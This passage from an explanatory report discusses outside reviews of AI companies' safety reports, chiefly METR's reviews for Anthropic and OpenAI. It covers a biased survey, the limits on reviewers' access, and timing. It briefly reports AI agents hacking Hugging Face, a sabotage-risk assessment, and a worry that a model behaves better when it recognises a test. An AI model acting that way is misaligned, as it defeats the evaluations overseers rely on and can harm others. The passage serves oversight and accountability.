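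The correction is small, and METR had more serious objections to the survey. "Below 50%" could mean 1% or 49%, so even 16 clear answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. The survey was also introduced as a main input to a decision about the model's risk level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". This wording could have nudged all 16 respondents towards reassuring answers. That would be a correlated error with no AI involved, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. METR recommended more neutral wording as well as more participants.

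### What outside reviewers can see

Reviewers can catch such errors only if they see more than the published report, and their access varies a lot:

- For a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) received the unredacted text, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also judged whether the redactions were justified and whether they removed anything important.
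- For the February risk report, METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it didn't, and METR wants to end such vetoes.
- At OpenAI, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days investigating how AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR (2026) notes that earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope.
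- For the four Claude incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with the option of an extension.

Outside reviews can change the substance of a safety report as well as its wording. After the 2025 pilot of its sabotage reports, Anthropic said that the drafting and the reviews had led it to substantially revise its account of how a model might cause harm. But reviewers depend on the company for much of their information, and a published review doesn't show what they would have found with more time or access.

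Outside reviews may also finish after the model's release. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the model's record after months of public use. METR (2026) reached a similar view of the sabotage report. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use with no major incident. A company deciding whether to release a more dangerous model wouldn't yet have evidence from public use.
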